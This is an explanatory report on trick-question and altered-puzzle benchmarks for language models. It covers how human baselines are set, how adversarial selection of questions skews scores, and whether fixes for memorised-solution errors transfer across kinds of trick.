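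However, no people took the text versions. The human participants saw coloured ink and had to answer quickly, while the models read labels without time pressure. Hou and colleagues also didn't test any closed commercial models. Their results show that irrelevant cues can disrupt some models far more than people, but not how large that difference is for the assistants most people use.

### Choices behind a human baseline

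Even when people and models see identical questions, "human performance" can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ widely. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid puzzles from the organisation ARC Prize, the leaderboard gives a human panel 100 per cent. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people solved all or part of each task within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task. The 120 tasks used to score models on the leaderboard averaged about 4.8 solvers each, so the average person scored roughly 53 per cent or lower.

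ARC Prize's website gives average human performance as 60 per cent but doesn't make clear which tasks that covers. Its technical paper gives 75 per cent, though easier training tasks probably raise that figure. A model that scores 65 per cent is therefore better than the average person by two of these figures, worse by the 75 per cent figure, and far below the panel.

A panel can score 100 per cent even if none of its members would do so alone. If each of nine people has an even chance of solving a task, the probability that none or only one of them succeeds is 10 in 512, so at least two succeed about 98 per cent of the time. The panel's score measures whether people can solve the task at all, which is useful for showing that a test is fair, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary person would do.

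Majority votes also change the human baseline. On the car wash question, 71.5 per cent of people chose "drive", so the majority in a random group of three would choose it about 80 per cent of the time, and the majority of the whole crowd did choose it. On the question about the hole, only 33.8 per cent were right, so at least two of three people would be right only about 27 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes people look better on questions that most of them get right and worse on the others. In a small panel, such as the nine participants behind the trick-question benchmark SimpleBench, one unusual person can also move the average noticeably.

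Time and incentives also affect how well people perform. In van Jaarsveld and colleagues' study, telling participants to be accurate nearly halved the rate at which they fell for distorted questions. ARC Prize paid its participants $5 for each solved task, on top of an attendance fee, but gave them 90 minutes in total instead of a fixed set of tasks. As *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out, participants who wanted to earn the most should have skipped hard puzzles quickly. Scores from a model with unlimited working space and a person in a hurry are therefore not directly comparable, even when the questions are the same.

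An average over many people differs from repeated answers by one model, as with GPT-5 and the car wash crowd. In the new reflection test of Weatherhead and colleagues, the four questions had success rates of 60.3, 28.7, 18.9 and 36.5 per cent. If everyone had the same chance of answering each question correctly, and the answers were independent, about 1.2 per cent of people would have got all four right, but 8 per cent did. Some people are consistently better at resisting lures, which an average conceals. A fairer comparison would ask the same people more than once and include many separately developed models.

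The choice of questions can also raise the human score. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, which excluded more than 300 candidate tasks. Some hard tasks still pass this filter by luck. If each person has a one in nine chance of solving a task, two or more of nine people will solve it about 26 per cent of the time. A fresh group would do worse on such tasks than the group that selected them. The same problem arises when researchers keep only questions on which raters agreed, and then quote those raters' agreement as the human baseline. This may apply to the raters of CORE-100, a set of paired questions, and is worth checking. Removing ambiguous questions is reasonable, but the baseline should come from people who had no part in the selection.

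### Performance and competence

A person who says that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark usually knows that it was Noah. Psychologists distinguish between performance, what someone does on a particular test, and competence, what that person knows or can do. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Firestone (2020) on how this distinction affects comparisons between people and machines. A wrong answer may mean that the person or machine lacks the competence, or that something about the test kept them from showing it.

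Researchers often apply the distinction to people but not to models. When a person misses the error about Moses, the usual explanation is a lapse, because a later question shows that the person knew the story. When a model's answer is to walk to the car wash, critics often conclude that it has no understanding of cars. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually corrected its answer after Jo's follow-up question, which serves roughly the same purpose as the knowledge check for people.

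The confidence task in Hou and colleagues' study gives a clearer example in models. The models answered two-choice questions and stated how confident they were. Hou and colleagues calculated how often a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one, with 50 per cent meaning that confidence was useless. People scored 71.4 per cent and models only 57.3. But a model also assigns a probability to each possible answer before it writes one. In the 41 models with these probabilities available for at least half the questions, they separated right from wrong answers 76.3 per cent of the time. The probabilities contained information about likely errors that the models' stated confidence did not. This resembles the lower confidence of people who fall for the Moses illusion.

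The distinction can also excuse too much, since anyone could blame any failure, human or artificial, on an unfair test and claim the competence was there all along. A better approach is to name the obstacle in advance, remove it for both sides and test again. If unclear wording caused the errors about the stew, they should mostly disappear when the story says the stove is across the room. If a model's default settings caused its errors about the car wash, it should recommend driving once it has room to reason. Errors that remain are better evidence of missing competence.

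For someone asking for advice, though, performance matters more. A user who follows an assistant's advice to walk to the car wash arrives without the car, even if the assistant could have corrected itself when asked.

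## What trick-question benchmarks measure

A model can fail the car wash question for reasons specific to that question. To find out how common such failures are, researchers collect many easy questions into a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring rule. *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024) was an early example. The best scores on later benchmarks have risen quickly, but interpreting a score requires knowing how the builders chose the questions and whether they also tested people on them.

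### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, with some trick questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it in *SimpleBench* as having 213 questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. Random guessing would score 16.7 per cent.

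The team keeps nearly all the questions private so they stay out of training data, but it has released ten, which SimpleBench's *Simple Bench Public* reproduces. In the first, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, an unstated number at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying an egg. The question is how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

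An average of five cubes a minute over four minutes makes 20 cubes, so 11 must have gone in at the start of the third minute. Both 11 and 20 are among the options, but the arithmetic is a distraction. The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a pan hot enough to fry an egg.

The standard prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer", which addresses the objection that a large ice cube might last for a minute. The instruction also hints that arithmetic may not be enough, a hint Opper's models didn't get with the car wash question.

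Early models did badly on SimpleBench. On the November 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7 per cent, below the guessing rate, as one would expect if the wrong options attract the model. The best of the 13 models in the original 2024 test, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7 per cent. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4 per cent, 14 points ahead of the next model. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records in a newsletter, reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable had taken first place with 81.9 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 79.6.

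Models are less likely to have memorised these answers than the answer to the car wash question, because few people outside the team have seen these questions. Developers could still have trained their models on similar ones. The rise therefore shows that newer models handle this style of question much better, but not whether they have become harder to mislead in general.

### The nine people behind the human baseline

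Philip, who created the benchmark and is known for the YouTube channel AI Explained, claimed in *Simple Bench* that English speakers, including bright secondary-school pupils, could score over 90 per cent. No one had measured human performance at that point. Nine people later averaged 83.7 per cent, but the team said it lacked the money to recruit enough volunteers for a statistically robust average.

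According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, each of the nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions, which would make 225 answers. These details can't be exactly right, because 188 correct answers out of 225 make 83.6 per cent and 189 make 84.0, and neither matches the reported average. If each person had a separate random selection, about a third of the questions would have had no human answer. This fits Epoch AI's statement that the nine people answered only some of the questions.

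With 225 answers, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way if all nine people were equally good at such questions, and larger if they differed in ability. The average for people like them could therefore plausibly be from 79 to 88 per cent.

Tabbit also lists scores from 8 September 2026 that put two models above the baseline, Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5. The company labels these scores unverified because it could not recheck the original source. On 16 November 2026 the SimpleBench website still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9 per cent, and said that people outperformed every model tested. Five days later the team had struck through the claim about people and was referring readers to another site, LM Council, for the latest scores. The change suggests that the team no longer considers people ahead, but it does not confirm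 the 86.6 per cent score.

Confirmation would not show whether the model is better or worse than the average person, because both 81.9 and 86.6 per cent lie within the sampling error of the human figure. The evidence supports only the claim that the best models went from about half the human score to roughly the same level in two years.

### BrainBench

Tang built BrainBench to find out how many other traps work like the car wash question. It has 100 questions, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. Tang based the kinds on published failures, online collections of AI mistakes and his own trials. Four models from Anthropic and four from OpenAI answered the questions without extra instructions, and another model marked the answers.

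Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking came first with 80.3 per cent, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came last with 39.7 per cent. The eight models averaged 40 per cent on the two hardest kinds of trap. One was the hidden physical constraint, as in the question about walking or sailing to the repair dock. The other was the wrong vantage point, where the place the question suggests has no view of the thing to be observed.

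Tang describes the average score of 40 per cent as near chance, but scores varied widely between models. On the questions with a hidden physical constraint, both GPT-4o models scored zero, while the other six averaged 53 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 73. Guessing between walking and sailing would be right half the time, so a score of zero means that the models fell for the lure on every question.

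The models scored highest, at 95 per cent, on questions about exponential growth. Tang suggests that their training data contained many classic examples, such as the lily pads that double in area every day until they cover a pond. That would fit a coverage gap, since this trap has the most famous examples. However, five questions are too few to establish it, and Tang did not examine any training data.

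The paper is also inconsistent about the number of runs. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 responses per model, but the results table lists only 300, or three runs per question. The scores for each kind of trap are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be with five questions and three runs.

The discrepancy affects what Tang calls consistency, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every run. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of being right in all of three runs, but a 35 per cent chance of being right in all of ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in 74.3 per cent of its responses and consistent on 58 per cent of the questions. Its consistency would probably have been lower with ten runs.

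The number of runs also matters when interpreting the effects of extended thinking, which Tang tested on two models. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 3.3 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 300, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0 points, or nine more. The table shows the changes for some kinds of trap as numbers of answers out of 15.

| Kind of trap | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
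|---|---|---|
| A remark is really a request or sarcasm | +4 | +5 |
| The question already states the answer | +3 | +3 |
| Hidden physical constraint | +2 | −1 |
| Scope of a word, such as "exactly" or "at least" | +2 | −3 |
| Common misconceptions in physics | −4 | 0 |
| Negations and exceptions | −2 | 0 |

Tang attributes the losses to overthinking, in which a model starts with the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. The data hardly support this, because a loss of four answers could come from two questions, and Tang's results include no kind of trap on which both models lost more than one answer. Both models gained in the first two rows, which is somewhat better evidence that thinking helps with those traps.

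Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score by only 2.6 points, so English wording does not explain most of the failures. But without a human baseline, nobody knows how many of the questions are as easy as Tang intended. On three questions, none of the eight models ever gave the expected answer. The models may share a weakness, or the expected answers may be open to dispute. Asking a few dozen people those three questions would help to show which.

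### Questions collected in a classroom

BrainBench reflects one person's view of where models fail. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) drew on a larger group for *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025 they asked students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university, to write five questions each that people would find easy and the leading chatbots got wrong. They kept 235 of about 287 submissions after removing duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily.

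Just under half of the tasks consist only of text. In the others, a model has to answer a question about a picture or draw a picture, such as one of a dog with five legs. Another model marked the answers, and on tasks with written answers its marks matched those of human markers 96.6 per cent of the time.

| Type of task | Best score | Next best from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-5.5, 84.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 83.3% |
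| Questions about pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.9% | GPT-5.5, 58.7% |
| Drawing pictures | Gemini 3 Pro Image, 54.8% | GPT-Image-2, 51.2% |

The standard errors are 3 to 7 points, so none of these three differences is a reliable lead. The evaluation included no Claude models and predates GPT-6 Astra. Like BrainBench, it has no human baseline, which Santelmo and colleagues name as a limitation.

Many of the tasks contain no misleading cues. Some ask for a string of an exact length or the number of objects in a picture, and no model got more than 57 per cent of the object-counting tasks right. Such failures probably have more to do with precision and perception than with being misled. Letting models run code, which ought to help with counting, lowered GPT-5.4's score on the text tasks from 78.9 to 73.6 per cent. Santelmo and colleagues found that models often wrote correct code but miscopied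 the text they fed into it. A low score on the whole set is therefore weak evidence of a robustness gap.

Models that did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten established tests, also tended to do well on the text tasks. Santelmo and colleagues take this as evidence that their benchmark measures general reasoning and isn't just a collection of unrelated tricks. The correlation shows that whatever improves models on standard tests usually helps here too, but it doesn't show that the cause is general reasoning, since developers of stronger models may also train them on a wider range of questions.

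Open models, whose parameters are publicly downloadable, did worse on the classroom questions than closed models with similar scores on the index. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers of some open models may have optimised them for well-known tests, which would make them look more robust than they are. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain the closed models' advantage if the two models the students mainly tried to defeat were closed, because that would have made the questions harder for closed models.

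### Adversarial selection

The students kept only questions that a chatbot got wrong. Building a test this way is called adversarial selection, and it can make a good model look very bad.

Suppose researchers write 1,000 easy questions and model A fails 50 of them. They discard the other 950 and publish the 50 as a benchmark. Model A scores 0 per cent on the benchmark, although it scored 95 per cent on all 1,000 questions. Any other model's score depends on how many of those 50 it also fails.

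| Model | Failures in the pool | Failures among the 50 kept | Score on the pool | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used to choose the questions | 50 | 50 | 95% | 0% |
| B, shares half its failures with A | 50 | 25 | 95% | 50% |
| C, fails independently of A | 50 | 2 or 3 | 95% | about 95% |
| D, weaker but shares few failures with A | 100 | 10 | 90% | 80% |

Models A, B and C perform equally well on the pool, but their benchmark scores range from 0 to about 95 per cent. Model D makes twice as many mistakes as B on the pool but scores 30 points higher on the benchmark. A later version of A will probably share more of A's failures than a competitor's model will, so the benchmark can also make one developer's models look worse than another's.

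Model A's score of zero holds only if it fails the same questions every time. Suppose it always misses 30 of the 50 but missed the other 20 by chance, and normally gets those right 98 per cent of the time. If the researchers ask all 50 again, it will answer about 20 correctly, and its score will rise from 0 to about 39 per cent without any change in the model.

Something similar may have happened with the classroom questions. The students were trying to defeat the chatbots of October 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, still averaged 70.6 per cent on the text questions when Santelmo and colleagues tested it, and it answered 82.4 per cent of them correctly at least once in four attempts. Some students may have used weaker models, left thinking switched off, or submitted mistakes that the model would not have repeated.

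Selection can also be much milder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of one seed question and three close variants. Five models each tried every candidate seed four times, and the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. If every attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of failure, a question would pass this filter 18 per cent of the time. Many of the questions kept may therefore be ones that models almost always get right.

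On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a recent set of easy questions with only mild selection, the top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated runs and variants of a question. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4 per cent. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the remaining mistakes.

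Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Adding these questions will keep the test difficult, but it will also lower the scores of unchanged models, so scores from before and after will not be comparable.

Some other benchmarks also select questions that are hard for models. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a test of factual knowledge whose questions were originally chosen to be hard for GPT-4 and then partly filtered to be hard for three later models. This is sensible, since developers can't use a test that every model passes to compare models or learn what to fix.

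### From benchmark scores to everyday use

A low score on a selected benchmark is good evidence that the failures exist, provided that the answers are sound and the failures recur. The benchmark can also be used to rank models on those items, but the ranking may not hold for other questions, as models B and D show.

The score does not measure how often users run into such failures, because that also depends on how common trick questions are. A model that gets a fifth of them wrong scores 80 per cent. If one request in 1,000 contains a trick question, users of that model will see one such mistake in 5,000 requests. If one request in 20 contains one, they will see one mistake in 100.

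Selection also distorts the comparison with people. Benchmark builders look for questions that people find easy and models find hard, so part of any gap in favour of people comes from how the questions were chosen. Most people got the question about dirt in a hole wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got it right, and a benchmark of questions like that one would make people look deficient in common sense.

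Another weakness of a set that contains only traps is that a model could do well by rejecting whatever answer looks obvious. Scoring questions in pairs can detect this habit. To estimate how often assistants mislead their users, researchers would need a random sample of real requests. They could have people mark the requests that contain a hidden constraint, then measure how often people and models miss it. By contrast, people wrote the SimpleBench, BrainBench and classroom questions because models were likely to get them wrong.

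## Altered puzzles and whether a fix carries over

When a model fails a newly written trick question, the wrong answer alone rarely shows what misled it. Altering a famous puzzle makes the cause clearer, because the original and its solution probably appeared many times in the model's training data. If the alteration changes the correct answer and the model still gives the old one, it has followed the familiar wording instead of the stated facts.

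One such puzzle starts with 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens every locker, and the second closes every second one. The third person changes every third locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open, and this continues until 100 people have walked past. Locker 12 changes once for each number that divides 12. These numbers pair up as 1 and 12, 2 and 6, and 3 and 4, so the locker changes an even number of times and ends up closed. Only square numbers have a divisor that pairs with itself, as 6 does for 36, so only the ten lockers with square numbers end up open.

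The altered version stops after the second person, who closes half the lockers. That leaves 50 open, and the solver doesn't need to think about divisors. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini answered 10 to both versions. A model that had miscounted would be more likely to say 49 or 51, so the answer suggests that Gemini was solving the original puzzle.

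### Ninety-seven puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues altered 97 well-known puzzles in this way, changing as few words as possible, and called the results "unpuzzles". They gave both versions to ten models, and four people marked the answers. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
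| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

The other three models lost between 34 and 40 points. All ten did worse on the easy version than on the hard one.

The markers also looked for unnecessary material carried over from the original puzzle. They found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Six of those 38 still reached the right answer, and the other 32 account for most of the 39 altered puzzles that o1 got wrong. In 22 cases, o1 gave the original solution almost unchanged.

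One of these was the Linda problem. The original puzzle describes an outspoken philosophy graduate and asks which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is right, because adding a condition cannot make a description more probable. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 recognized the classic problem, explained the rule about added conditions and chose "bank teller".

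A model can make the same mistake and still give the right answer. Another puzzle has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one. In the original puzzle, with 13, 15 and 17, they can never all become the same colour, and the proof uses remainders after division by three. Instead of using the simple pairing, o1 applied that proof to the new numbers, found that it no longer ruled out maroon, and concluded that they could all become maroon.

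These failures could also mean that the models can't solve the simple problems at all. To check, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, turning the chameleons into football fans who switch teams. For these 64 puzzles, the average accuracy of nine models was 68 per cent on the originals, 52 on the altered versions and 62 on the rewritten ones. Removing the familiar wording recovered 10 of the 16 percentage points lost, which is good evidence that the wording caused much of the loss.

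However, the way Malek and colleagues built the set exaggerates the effect. They told puzzle writers to check that large models still gave the original solution to the altered version, and to try again if they didn't. But they kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. The percentages therefore don't show how often models would recall the old solution on unscreened altered puzzles.

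### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models on them. The paper's title, *PHANTOM RECALL*, is their term for when a model confidently repeats a memorised solution that no longer fits. The best model, o3, solved 59.7 per cent of the altered puzzles, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4. GPT-4o solved 29.5 per cent. The five open models ranged from 22.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 49.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

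According to the abstract, models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and did much worse than people on the altered ones. The paper gives no scores for either comparison, so the size of the models' drop and their gap with people are unknown. Its chart of "human" accuracy shows how human markers graded the models' answers, not how well people solved the puzzles.

Some of the expected answers are also open to dispute. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all claimed that the lions in the altered version would be dead or too weak to hurt him, clearly recalling the original. But the expected answer is the room of fire, on the grounds that the fire is in a fireplace. Many people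 would avoid that room, since the puzzle describes it as "full of fireplace of raging fires".

In another puzzle, there is an ant on each corner of a triangle. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide and the expected answer is a probability of zero. The models answered three quarters, which is correct if each ant chooses its direction at random. One of them explained that it had read the phrase as picking a direction at random. The answer may come from recall of the original puzzle or from a sensible repair of a garbled sentence.

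To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues divided 50 solutions by the open models into steps and had GPT-4o classify each step. Between 46 and 51 per cent of the steps were sound, and roughly 25 to 35 per cent reached a wrong conclusion. When a step started from a faulty premise, the most common fault was insufficient evidence (24 to 27 per cent), followed by unsupported assumptions (21 to 23 per cent) and misrepresenting the puzzle's facts (18 to 22 per cent).

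These figures are weak evidence of the cause, because GPT-4o agreed with human markers only 71 per cent of the time and no category covers solutions remembered from the original puzzle. An answer that repeats the original's three years of hunger could be classified as an "unsupported assumption" or a "misrepresentation". Malek and colleagues' count of carried-over material is better evidence.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also wrote a prompt meant to prevent the errors. In it, they told the models to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions, assume nothing unstated and check the answer at the end. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points in the five open models, which is 7 to 15 more puzzles out of 149. The models had therefore failed some puzzles they were able to solve. Even with the prompt, the best open model solved only 56.4 per cent. The gains may be smaller on other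 puzzles, because the researchers refined the prompt by watching models fail on benchmark problems.

### The same altered riddles for people and models

Unaltered riddles are a less informative test of newer models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5, on the same set of puzzles written by people. At least one of them solved 72 of the 75 riddles that all nine had answered. This result doesn't show whether the models worked out the answers or remembered them.

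Both people and AI models have been tested on altered riddles. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday follows Sunday. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

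| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People got about one in five of the altered puzzles wrong, while models got about half wrong. The difference is larger for the specific mistake of looking for a trick that isn't there. People interpreted 11.6 per cent of the altered riddles non-literally, compared with 49.7 per cent for the models. Across both kinds of riddle, people and models had almost the same accuracy, 65.8 and 67.9 per cent, so a test that used only one kind would have made one side look far better than the other.

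A defender of the models could say it is reasonable to expect a trick, since nearly every text shaped like a riddle contains one. People don't normally ask how three girls with three umbrellas stayed dry. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whatever one calls it, the models aren't checking whether the question needs a trick. The human scores support this reply, because the participants had the same reason to suspect a trick and mostly gave the plain answer anyway.

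The conditions favoured people in some ways, however. People had no time limit, while the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation and, according to the paper, ran without thinking enabled. Each person also saw three genuine and three altered riddles in random order, and could have noticed that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each question alone. The participants came from Princeton University's volunteer pool, so they may not represent people in general. A fairer comparison would give each person a single riddle and run the models with thinking enabled.

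Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model remembered the original riddles, by giving it the first 40 per cent of a riddle's words and asking for the rest. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is what we would expect if models repeat the memorised solution when it no longer applies. But remembering the riddles does not have to cause failure. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of them almost word for word, yet Gemini solved the altered versions more than twice as often as Claude. The paper does not identify what caused this difference.

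Memorised solutions probably interfere mainly when a puzzle is as widely copied as the one about the lockers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that several solutions became valid, including the original one. If the three open models tested had memorised the original solutions, they should have favoured them. Instead, they chose them at rates close to a forecast based on simple search procedures, from 0.05 percentage points below it to 0.60 points above, with a margin of error of about five or six points. It is not known whether the models had seen these puzzles in training.

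### When only the numbers change

An older test, the Alice in Wonderland problem, isn't an altered version of a famous puzzle. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If she has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters. The number of brothers makes no difference, and anyone who understands the problem for one pair of small numbers can solve it for any other.

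In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of a puzzle that differed only in the numbers. In 60 trials of each version, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one and almost never on another. GPT-4 averaged 48 per cent correct, GPT-4o 59 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent. Most other models scored well below 40 per cent, and several never answered correctly.

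Three control problems kept the same opening and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | Basic family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Models that had scored close to zero on the original did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. The third control is the most informative because it has the same answer and arithmetic as the original. The models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice among the girls, but they went wrong when they had to do this from the brother's point of view.

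The swings are consistent with a robustness gap, since a detail that should not matter decided whether the model was right. With only four versions, though, it is hard to tell which numbers cause trouble or why, and Nezhurina and colleagues call this lack of variety a key limitation. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to school mathematics problems. According to Malek and colleagues, it found that accuracy fell when the numbers changed or irrelevant information was added, but Nezhurina and colleagues argue that strong models such as GPT-4o handled its variations well.

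Reasoning models did better on a version about Alice's friends instead of her siblings, although many of their scores still swung widely. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8 per cent. A smaller model trained on worked reasoning scored 94.3 per cent on a test of advanced school mathematics but 0.3 per cent on Alice's friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did much better, averaging above 70 per cent across this and two harder versions, with only small swings. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the altered riddles give a better picture of models from 2026.

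### Training on one version and testing on another

Nezhurina and colleagues also ran something close to a transfer test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on many examples generated from the original Alice problem, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on most of the four versions of that problem. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but poorly on a version with nearly the same structure that mentioned both Alice and Bob.

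Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, though the researchers had not trained it. Anthropic released it in June 2024, a month after the Alice problem became public. It solved the original and the Bob version almost every time but did badly on the version with both names, which was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original, but they cannot confirm this, and the version with both names may be harder for models. The Llama experiment shows that training on the original is enough to produce the pattern, but it does not establish that this happened to Claude.

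Both results resemble Jia and Liang's, in which a retrained reading model failed again when the distracting sentence moved to the start of the paragraph. They also have the same weakness, because the Llama training used a single template. The test was a close variant of the training problem, so it cannot show whether practice on altered riddles, for example, would help with hidden constraints.

Another result from Nezhurina and colleagues suggests that practice in working through problems can help with a trick the practice didn't include. They tested s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on a small collection of worked reasoning unrelated to the Alice problem. It averaged 69.8 per cent on the version about friends, while the largest conventional models averaged well below 20 per cent across that version and the two harder ones. The benefit isn't reliable, since the model that scored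 0.3 per cent had also trained on worked reasoning, and s1.1-32B's scores still varied widely with the numbers used in the puzzle.

Comparing older and newer models also gives mixed evidence. On Malek and colleagues' altered puzzles, OpenAI's models improved from 19.6 per cent for GPT-4o to 74.2 for o3, and Google's from 17.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models came out before the set was public, so developers could not have trained them on it, but they could have used similar puzzles, because altered classics were already a popular way to embarrass chatbots in 2024. The screening may also have lowered the older models' scores in particular, if the writers used those models to choose the puzzles.

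Newer models are not automatically better at Fascendini and colleagues' riddles when they answer without thinking. Google's scores rose from 47.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but OpenAI's hardly changed, with 46.1 for GPT-4.1 and 43.3 for GPT-5.4.

### Which explanation fits better

If models have a robustness gap as well as coverage gaps, new alterations should keep fooling them more often than they fool people, even after training on older ones. With coverage gaps alone, most new alterations would fool models no more often than they fool people.

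The second prediction fits most of these results better. Eight of the nine models did worse than people on the altered riddles, and training on the Alice problem did not carry over even to a close variant. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as people on those riddles, and s1.1-32B improved on a problem unlike those it was trained on, so the weakness is not inevitable in language models. The models also gave short answers to the riddles without thinking first, so those results are weak evidence about assistants that reason at length before replying.

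None of these experiments cleanly tested whether a fix transfers across several kinds of trick. Fascendini and colleagues call it an open question whether training on altered riddles would reduce the mistakes, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

### What a clean transfer test would need

Researchers could start with an open model and a dozen kinds of trick, such as altered riddles, hidden constraints, false premises and irrelevant numbers. They would train one copy on eight kinds and test it on the other four, then repeat this with different kinds left out. They would give a second copy the same amount of training on ordinary questions, since any extra training can change how a model answers. They would train a third on a single kind of trick, using the same total number of examples. Comparing the third copy with the first would show whether variety matters, which the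 experiments with one template could not show.

A simple measure of the result is the transfer ratio:

*T* = (gain on the kinds left out) / (gain on the kinds practised)

Both gains are relative to the copy trained on ordinary questions. Suppose that copy scores 40 per cent on every kind, and practice raises the score to 90 per cent on the practised kinds and 50 per cent on the others. Then *T* is 10/50, or 0.2, and most of the improvement is specific to the tricks in the training. A value near 1 would mean the model had learnt something general. The ratio means little if scores on the practised kinds hardly improve, because its denominator is then close to zero.

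With 400 questions from the kinds left out, the sampling error on a score near 50 per cent would be about five percentage points either way. But a model tends to get questions of the same kind right or wrong together, so adding more kinds would reduce the error more than adding questions to the existing ones. The question writers should not screen the questions against any model in the test. The test should also include unaltered riddles and ordinary questions alongside the trick questions, because a model could improve on altered riddles just by taking everything literally.

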